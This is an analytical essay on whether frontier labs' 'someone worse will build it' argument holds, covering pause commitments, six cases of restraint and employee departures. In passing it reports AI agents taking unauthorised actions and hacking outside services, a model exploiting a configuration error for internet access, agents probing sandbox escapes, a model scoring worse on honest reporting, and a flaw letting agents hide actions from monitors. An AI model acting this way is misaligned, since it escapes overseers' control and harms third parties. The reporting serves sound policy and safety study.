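Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite of its framework in August because the old one no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still using the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks, the first time it had given any model that rating. It responded by requiring stronger safeguards, whereas the clause about rivals allows weaker ones.

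### Anthropic's conditional pause

In June 2026 Anthropic tied a possible slowdown to its rivals' pace rather than their safeguards. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the statement in full. The company said it would help build systems that let developers verify that others had slowed or stopped. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

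Anthropic was predicting its own behaviour, not making a promise, and nobody could test the prediction until the verification systems existed. According to Quartz, Anthropic thought that one lab pausing alone would only change who leads. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A single Chinese developer near the frontier could presumably prevent the condition from being met.

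A sincere player in a stag hunt would say what Anthropic said, but so would a lab that wanted to keep racing and expected the others never to stop. If every lab published the same statement, they could all pause or all race without breaking their word, so somebody would still have to arrange for them to stop together. Anthropic's promise to hold discussions with other companies and policymakers is a first step toward that.

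OpenAI took a similar position in October, when its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed pacing development through "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring.

### Shifting interests and new evidence

The companies made their most demanding promises when they had less money at stake. OpenAI had no for-profit subsidiary when it wrote its Charter. Anthropic was trying to raise up to $5 billion in the year it promised to pause. In May 2026, three months after it dropped that promise, investors valued it at $965 billion. Motivated reasoning would explain this pattern, but a sincere company could also have changed its policy because of what it learned in those years.

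Anthropic found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time laboratory trials finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would see the danger and coordinate stricter safeguards before its models needed them. Instead, governments put more weight on competitiveness and growth.

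The main lesson for OpenAI may have been that the Charter described the wrong kind of race, one in which a single project approached a finish line. By 2026 several labs were within months of one another and improving steadily, so OpenAI had no obvious moment to step aside and no single project to assist.

These lessons justify rewriting the promises, but not necessarily weakening them. When a test is ambiguous, for instance, a company can act as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with its biological safeguards. Anthropic says the ambiguity mainly made it harder to persuade other companies and governments. That is a reason to want better evidence, but not to give up a promise about its own conduct.

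Anthropic also made smaller revisions to its policy that had nothing to do with rivals. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, the company extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It said that frequent testing had crowded out better testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it decided that these protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from users who got around the safeguards.

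Both explanations are plausible, and an organisation that tries to follow its own rules will find that some are badly written. Still, Anthropic relaxed these requirements around the time they began to cause it trouble. It has made the policy stricter in other ways. It now publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of them.

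Internal records could help to establish whether Anthropic dropped the promise because of what it had learned or out of self-interest. They might show whether staff estimated how rivals would respond to a pause, and whether they considered a narrower exception first. The company could also say in advance how many months count as a "significant lead". If it waits until it has a highly capable model, it will choose the number when a high one would save it the most money.

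Anthropic blamed the change partly on the political climate and the lack of collective action, and both have improved somewhat since February. If those were its real reasons, it should restore a firmer commitment to pause as other developers accept limits, and doing so would be the best evidence that they were. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company intends to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by that date. The framework could include a new commitment. Anthropic may also extend the six-week delay to its next model, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

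OpenAI will face a similar test when it finishes rewriting its framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If the new framework makes this a firm requirement but lets OpenAI relax it when a rival is careless, the company will have kept the exception that is easiest to misuse.

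## What happened when developers held back

If the replacement argument is right, a careful developer that holds back should lose its place to a less careful one. Developers have held back at least six times since 2021, which allows a rough check of what followed.

| Case | How long the restraint lasted | Did a rival move ahead? | Was that rival less careful? | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
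| Google's chatbots, 2021 | Nearly two years | Yes, OpenAI | Probably, about releases | Back at the frontier within three years |
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | About a year | Yes, OpenAI | Disputed | Ahead by 2026, on some accounts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Months | OpenAI caught up within four months | Not clearly | Stayed at the frontier |
| OpenAI's pause, summer 2026 | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | No clear sign of it | Its main rival paused some training too | Released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
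| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI dropped the model | No clear sign of it | Not clearly | Released a successor in November |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Too early to say | Too early to say | Shares rose about 7% |

### Google and the first chatbots

Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In May 2021 the company demonstrated LaMDA, a fluent chatbot, but didn't open it to the general public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company opened its own chatbot, Bard, the following March.

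Of the six cases, this one fits the replacement argument best, because Google was ahead but hesitated, and OpenAI, which was more willing to release, took the lead. In February 2023 OpenAI's partner Microsoft rushed out a Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, that insulted and threatened some users. Google then gave up much of its caution to catch up.

Google had other reasons for waiting besides safety, though. It had a reputation to protect, and a good chatbot might have drawn people away from the search adverts that earned most of its money. It later caught up. In November 2025 its Gemini 3 model beat OpenAI's on many benchmarks, and Altman declared a code red of his own. Google could recover from falling behind because it had huge profits and made its own AI chips, but a startup might not have survived the same mistake.

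### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and had started deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude went on sale in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT appeared.

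By waiting, Anthropic lost the chance to introduce the public to chatbots, but it still recovered. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. This is evidence against the forecast Anthropic gave investors in 2023, that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. Anthropic was itself behind when it made the forecast.

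The restraint may also have delayed the AI boom. ChatGPT set it off at the end of November, and an earlier release of Claude could have started it up to eight months sooner. But the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If they are right, Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI even while withholding Claude.

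### How quickly rivals catch up

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding and combining software vulnerabilities, only to selected organisations. It wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that by 7 August the company had determined that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Defenders therefore had at most about four months before a second company had a comparable model. But OpenAI behaved much as Anthropic had and did not simply put Astra on sale. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies were by then releasing some models to selected partners first.

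Earlier advances spread about as fast. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024, and Google released an experimental reasoning model that December. Amodei's estimate is similar. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He has an interest in that number, because a small gap makes his company's six-week delay look more generous, but it is consistent with the release dates.

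With gaps this small, a leader can lose first place by pausing for a few months. If rivals continue at the same speed, a six-week pause would cut a three-month lead to seven weeks, and would put a company with a one-month lead about two weeks behind. That matters only if two weeks can decide anything. Google and Anthropic both came back after being behind for much longer.

### OpenAI's pauses

Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The company first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and so were many Astra workloads that did not yet meet the new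 security standard. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra sixteen days after describing the pause. Less than a week after that, Axios reports, it revealed that a stronger unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. This doesn't fit the replacement argument, which implies that acting alone should have been dangerous.

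OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, was pausing at the same time, so OpenAI's pause does not show that a lab can pause alone without losing ground. After its own agents took unauthorised actions, Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It made this public only on 1 September. Each company was responding to its own accidents, not copying the other, and two leading labs partially slowed down at once without any agreement or law requiring it.

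Both pauses were also narrow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, so this pause lasted less than a month. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's maintainers released a repaired version.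 The pause therefore produced a public benefit to weigh against any ground OpenAI lost to worse developers.

### The model OpenAI dropped

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what its users had authorised and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.

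Customers who wanted a better model had to wait only until November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout. But OpenAI did hold back a finished model despite strong competition. A company that used safety purely as a pretext would have been more likely to release the model and promise improvements, unless it feared that another accident would hurt it more than the delay.

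### Anthropic's six weeks

Among the recent cases, Anthropic's latest delay comes closest to a voluntary sacrifice, because no accident prompted it. Amodei says the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the much longer waiting period that Amodei wants required by law.

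Some readers suspected the delay was less than it seemed. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't currently rule that out. But it doesn't as easily explain moving more than 100 people to security work, since they can't build models while they do it. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would probably expose the delay if it were a sham.

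Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the delay was announced. If investors had expected the delay to give OpenAI the lead, the price should have fallen. A delay that pleases shareholders is also weak evidence that a company will put safety above money.

The share price may not have reflected what investors thought of the delay. VandeHei and Allen report that on the same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. An investor could have bought the shares because the models were so capable.

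### Which company is more careful

The replacement argument holds only if a rival catches up and is less careful than the developer that held back. There is little outside evidence on whether rivals are less careful.

Ratings of company policy have tended to favour Anthropic. In its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the AI race, gave Anthropic its highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Those grades are more than a year old, and they mostly concern what companies disclose, promise and study.

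Neither company has a clearly better record on accidents. Axios reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that gave it internet access. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, whereas Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July. But OpenAI carried out a broad review, and a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents. Anthropic's July incidents happened in tests for which it had removed the models' usual cyber safeguards.

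The causes also look similar. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies at least partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic described Mythos 5's failure as "motivated reasoning" because the model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

Outsiders have looked more closely at OpenAI's internal safeguards than at Anthropic's. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups have not checked the fixes. Anthropic has agreed to an independent review with METR, which should make a fairer comparison possible.

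Days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. The coalition was judging Anthropic against an absolute standard, so someone can agree with it and still think Anthropic is the safest lab.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposed that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and about 60% if anyone else does. On those numbers, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But the policy grades put Anthropic only slightly ahead of OpenAI, and neither company has a clearly better record on accidents, so this evidence doesn't support a gap of 20 percentage points.

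The argument has little room for error if the rival is only slightly more dangerous. In the earlier worked example, where the rival was twice as dangerous, staying in the race lowered the overall risk by nine points. If the risk is instead 18% when the careful firm leads and 22% when the rival does, and the careful firm has the same 60% chance of leading, staying lowers the overall risk from 22% to 19.6%. That benefit disappears if the firm's presence speeds up the race enough to add 2.4 points to both risks.

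### Whether the careful companies sped up the race

Some critics in the AI safety community, including former supporters of Anthropic, think its founders sped up the race by much more than that and call them "moderate accelerationists". The critics' best evidence predates Anthropic.

Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Hao's later book on OpenAI, he wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand Nvidia chips, when a few dozen was considered a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei wanted to scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that OpenAI would gain a lead and have time to make the model safe.

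OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. By Hao's account, the launch led DeepMind to put more resources into language models and researchers at Meta to ask for the same. In January 2020, several of Anthropic's future founders had published research on "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. Anyone could read it and conclude that a bigger model was worth paying for.

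This episode directly tested the plan to get ahead first and be careful afterwards, and the plan failed. The people who created the lead did not control how the company used it. Anthropic's founders have more control over their company, but since November they have also had public shareholders.

Critics also dispute that somebody else would have done the same. Google had invented the transformer and could easily have paid for a giant model. Hao writes that Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power to train one, but that Google's leaders wouldn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague project. On this view, chatbots arrived some years earlier because of OpenAI. That is a guess, but a reasonable one given Google's long hesitation.

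If the critics are right, "someone will build it anyway" was a poor prediction in 2019 and became a good one because people acted on it. At least three companies are now at the frontier, and if any one of them stopped, the others would carry on. A founder can't justify the decisions of 2019 by pointing to rivals that those decisions helped create, but a company deciding what to do in 2026 still has to take existing rivals into account.

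Defenders of Anthropic's founders reply that OpenAI might well have built GPT-3 without Amodei, though later. Alec Radford had started the GPT project, Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scale, and Altman and Brockman were both pushing for something big.

Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, has offered a different defence: if developers had gone more slowly, unused computing power would have piled up, and someone could later have exploited it all in one sudden and disruptive jump. Critics answer that manufacturers produced so many chips because the labs demanded them. Both effects could be real, but the defence works only to the extent that the chips would have existed anyway.

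The case against Anthropic's conduct after 2021 is weaker. The company held Claude back for a year, and its early releases were mostly not far ahead of rivals', though it did compete on capability. In July 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times ChatGPT's limit, and in October 2024 Anthropic released an early agent that could operate a computer. Even the critics doubt that these were major advances. By then ChatGPT had already brought Google, Meta and many investors into the race, so one more competitor probably changed less than GPT-3 had.

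The charge has become more serious again now that Anthropic is in the lead. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and some say it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy despite many mistakes, but the record can't show how fast the field would have moved without the company.

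### Why six cases can't settle it

None of the six cases has a control group, so nobody can observe what would have happened if Claude had been on sale in the summer of 2022, or if OpenAI had trained through August 2026 without stopping.

The cases are also unlikely to be a fair sample. The companies in them were strong enough to recover, and people forget startups that held back and later failed. Labs also choose which delays to announce and when. Anthropic, for example, waited until September to describe a pause that followed its July incidents.

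The recent cases are too mild to test the companies' claim that a lab that stopped for a long time while its rivals continued would lose its influence to someone worse. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, covered only part of the work, and sometimes coincided with a rival's pause. In the two longer cases, in 2021 and 2022, Google and Anthropic each held back a product but kept training models.

Anthropic's current delay could become a better test. The company says it will extend the delay if its security and alignment aren't good enough by January. If it extended the delay by several months while OpenAI and Google kept training, outsiders could see whether Anthropic fell behind, whether its rivals became more or less careful, and whether candidates, customers and governments stopped listening to it.

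## What former and current employees say about the argument

Employees can see things that release dates and share prices don't show, such as how colleagues talk about rivals when a safety measure would delay a model. Eight people who left OpenAI or Anthropic between 2024 and 2026 have publicly explained why, and only some of them blame the replacement argument.

| Who left | When | Main reason given | Bearing on the replacement argument |
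|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI | February 2024 | Distrust of how leaders made risky decisions | Saw no serious effort to check whether racing was necessary |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly near AGI | Doubted that OpenAI was the careful developer |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety work lost out to products | None directly |
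| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Wanted independence and freedom to publish | Opposed a race against autocracies |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | November 2024 | Alarm at the pace of development | Described a trap that catches careful labs too |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | None |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | Difficulty of acting on one's values | Unclear |
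| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | The race to self-improving AI | Says the argument keeps Anthropic racing |

### Departures with other causes

Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. He wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he joined Anthropic. Someone who believed the replacement argument but decided that OpenAI was not the careful developer would make the same move. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman point out in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic itself began with OpenAI staff who left over safety. Resigning from a lab in protest therefore doesn't always mean rejecting the argument.

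Hitzig's complaint had the least to do with rivals. She feared that advertising could manipulate people by drawing on what they tell a chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs. Global News quotes her as writing that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer."

Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that employees constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. This could describe rationalization. But in the passages the press quoted, he doesn't say where the pressure came from, and he was also worried about bioweapons and a series of other crises. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* calls his wording vague, which is fair, so the letter is weak evidence for either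 side.

Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, wrote in his farewell essay that he had tried to be impartial but was sure some bias remained, because it is hard to judge an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He also thought a zero-sum race between democracies and autocracies would encourage both to cut corners.

Adler, a safety researcher, wrote in January 2025 that the labs were "stuck in a really bad equilibrium". He argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible speeds up, because others can cut corners to catch up. This situation is close to Carlsmith's stag hunt, and it can arise without anyone deceiving themselves.

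### Coxon's account of two labs

Coxon gives the most direct description of how the argument is used inside a company. He spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reports that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He also said that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If so, their public fear of AI is sincere, but they could still have talked themselves into thinking that their own company must lead.

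One of Coxon's remarks does suggest motivated reasoning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he sometimes sensed "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. Exaggerating the danger from a particular competitor is an error that would suit Anthropic. It also resembles the experiment in which people thought too badly of their own partner but judged people in general fairly. But Coxon hedged the remark heavily, and Axios gives no example. Some fear of OpenAI was also reasonable that summer, since its agents had hacked another company.

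Coxon accepts part of the argument. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and did not think it was cutting corners. But he worried that competition would eventually make it skip steps in overseeing its models. In his view, even the most careful company can't responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments step in or the labs slow down together.

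Coxon can agree with Anthropic about its rivals and still think racing is wrong. The five premises compare staying in the race with leaving it, and he thinks there is a third option. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more viable, and suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic start with limits on self-improving AI. He argued that rushing to solve alignment "should require extraordinary confidence that no better trajectories exist."

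### Saunders's principles

William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, tried to work out how people in a race could tell whether the race was necessary or they were fooling themselves. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), he wrote that he used to imagine himself as a physicist joining the Manhattan Project to keep Hitler from being the only one with an atomic bomb. He wanted rules that would still guide him well if he was biased or if someone was manipulating him.

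He defines racing using two people, Alice and Bob. Alice is racing if she does something that would otherwise be bad for everyone else, and justifies it by saying that it helps her beat Bob and that the world is better off if she wins. This covers any use of the replacement argument. Alice counts as racing even if she thinks her speed has no effect on Bob's.

Four of his eight principles are about races:

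- **Have an exit strategy.** Write down what would make you stop, such as a comfortable lead or a change that makes the rival less dangerous. A lab would not have to close. It could keep selling products and make its existing models more reliable.
- **Know where your rivals are.** Saunders warns against racing your own shadow. A rival may be close behind only because it copies you, in which case it might never overtake. A lab that cites China should rely on people who actually track Chinese data centres.
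- **Estimate how much worse a rival's victory would be**, and compare that with the risks of racing. Saunders thought some Western labs were more responsible than others, but was unsure by how much.
- **Seriously try the alternatives**, including negotiation, recruiting the rival's scientists, and competing on safety instead of capability.

A leader who can't say what would end the race, or hasn't checked how close the rival is, may be right to race but has no good way to know that.

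The other principles apply to any decision that risks disaster. Saunders wants these decisions to include people with no money or power at stake, and he doesn't want to give power to anyone others can't hold accountable. He also thinks that someone who can no longer follow their own principles should probably leave.

He also says that an action whose benefits are only 1.1 times its harms doesn't justify imposing a serious risk on others, though a ratio of 10 might. The earlier worked example includes a case with the lower ratio. The careful firm's presence cuts the overall risk by 11 percentage points, nine by sometimes beating its rival and two by setting an example, but adds 10 by speeding up the race. Staying therefore lowers the risk by one point on balance, which isn't enough to justify it by Saunders's standard.

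Saunders says he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, because some failures are permanent. A defender of the labs can answer that a catastrophe caused by a careless rival is just as permanent, and that a rule only careful developers follow leaves that rival without careful competitors. Saunders chose his principles by asking what everyone in a similar position should do. That is a good way to write a law, but it is less helpful to a company whose competitors ignore the principles.

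Saunders's experience at OpenAI shows why he wanted outsiders involved. The first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it had rated a Critical risk. By Saunders's account, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether the company might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed to holding back High and Critical models unless it could reduce the risk. He gives the company some credit for this, but the chief executive still had the main say and could overrule the safety advisers.

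The executive may have had a reasonable case in mind, such as releasing a dangerous model to defend against a worse one. Saunders objected that the company would be deciding for everyone else whether to take the risk.

He saw no serious attempt at OpenAI to follow the principles on racing, though he later gave partial credit for one alternative that did not succeed. He thought the Charter's promise to step aside was mostly unrealistic.

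Saunders also faulted Anthropic, which had persuaded California lawmakers to amend SB 1047 so that it no longer created a state office for frontier models. Anthropic called the office's mandate too vague. He replied that the company could have asked for lower fines instead, leaving the state with experts able to judge risky decisions. He drafted his principles before reading Anthropic's position, so he probably didn't design them to condemn it.

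### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

Saunders hoped he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944. Rotblat wrote in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, that he had started working on the bomb in Britain after convincing himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned that Germany had given up its project, he asked to go home.

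Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat recalled several reasons why they stayed. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether their predictions were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others said the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

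When the argument for building the bomb shifted from Germany to Japan, the conclusion stayed the same. AI leaders have likewise changed the rival they name without changing their plans. Both cases are ambiguous as evidence of motivated reasoning, because the war with Japan was real and so are today's Chinese labs. The scientists' curiosity and career interests are more revealing, because they had nothing to do with the original reason for building the bomb. The same motives would also tempt a researcher at an AI lab who owned no shares in it.

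Rotblat's choice was clearer than any that AI researchers face. His reason for working on the bomb depended on one fact about one enemy, and that fact changed, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still have serious competitors. The nearest equivalent would be those competitors accepting limits that outsiders can verify. Anyone who sincerely believes the replacement argument should then stop racing.

Rotblat was writing forty years later, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, and he may have remembered his colleagues' motives as neater than they were. His resignation did not stop the bomb, and his example could hardly have influenced his colleagues at the time, because he had agreed not to discuss his reasons with them and to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

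### Why others stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. He later added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

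The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents Coxon and Hubinger as disagreeing about whether the same reasoning was good enough to justify staying. Coxon decided it wasn't, and Hubinger decided it was. But their jobs also differed. Coxon helped make models more capable, so his leaving took a little effort out of the race. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose someone who works on making its models safe. Because of this difference, both could have chosen correctly even if they agreed about everything else.

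Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, described the company's motives as mixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He was speaking for himself, and added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. His explanation is plausible, and it makes the replacement argument a real reason alongside commercial pressure.

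*We Should Slow Down*, a post supporting the July employees' statement on pacing, does not mention careless rivals. Its author, who missed the chance to sign the statement while on vacation, thinks that competition and the need to pay off debts drive the two leading companies, and that only government can slow them.

Joe Carlsmith has explained at length why someone who fears AI would join a lab. In late 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied AI risk, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might well play an important part in that. He also believed no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

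He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A frontier company can show others how to test for dangers, share credible evidence of them and support suitable regulation, and he judged that these benefits outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race. He was less sure of that than he wanted to be. He also thought his own work could be worthwhile even if the company was harmful overall.

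An employee who accepts that last point doesn't need the replacement argument. The point makes individual decisions easier to defend, but a harmful company could use it to recruit many well-meaning people, whose presence would make the company look safer than it was. Carlsmith recognised this problem and published his disagreements with Anthropic partly to limit it. He also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone.

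Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said that if he ran an AI company, he would pause when a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it was unclear whether the model was dangerous, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on.

Karnofsky treats the effect of stopping as an open question, which is more honest than assuming that nobody would follow. But he would ask his policy team and people with contacts at other labs to answer it. Their evidence would be ambiguous and a lot of money would be at stake, which are the conditions in which motivated reasoning is most likely.

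### Changing their minds

Several insiders say new evidence changed their views, though mostly about how dangerous AI is. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes Amodei as saying that "over the last few months" he had become convinced of the need for more prudence. Hubinger said that AI was starting to improve itself faster than Anthropic had expected. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now favours both binding rules and voluntary steps to slow down.

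Coxon changed his mind about the argument itself. He joined Anthropic because he saw it as the more careful lab, but within months he concluded that a careful lab was not enough.

None of these people describes a lab that found its rivals less dangerous than it had thought and decided it had less need to lead. Such discussions would probably be confidential, so their absence from public testimony is only weak evidence. But a lab could publish an example to show that its belief depends on the facts.

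### Money, silence and selection

Saunders writes that people leaving OpenAI could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company, and that OpenAI kept these terms secret from current employees. Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024, after they became public, and he kept his shares. Critics have also faulted Anthropic for secret non-disparagement agreements. Readers can therefore infer little about the views of people who left under such terms and stayed silent.

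Resigning was expensive for Coxon too, because Anthropic's staff had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested, and he left after four, with the company preparing to go public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that some critics call the labs' warnings hype to raise their valuations and attract rules that favour them. That charge is hard to apply to someone who gave up his shares. He still owns part of OpenAI, which he criticised more harshly than Anthropic.

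Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. His post also brought him a large audience, with more than 115 million views within about a day. Gizmodo notes that he admitted he wasn't revealing any secrets about what AI leaders believe. His testimony is valuable mainly as the judgement of someone who had worked at both companies.

Employees who stay have the opposite financial interest. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares for the time being, but acknowledged that they could bias him. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, and to reconsider the shares later. He valued the money partly because he could give it away, so even an employee who wants to donate has a reason to want the company to succeed.

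Another Anthropic employee replied that the value of his shares barely affected his decisions. He thought his social circle, his prestigious job and his wish not to hurt people's feelings biased him more. He may be right, and Bénabou's model of groupthink doesn't require people to own shares either. But a critic answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there.

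Public testimony also overrepresents people who are unhappy. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 employees think the replacement argument has become an excuse. Six of them leave, and three of those six speak out. Of the other 70, seven leave and one speaks out. Three of the four former employees who spoke out would then hold a view that only 30% of the staff held. An anonymous survey of the 87 remaining employees would be much more representative, since 24 of them, or about 28%, would hold that view.

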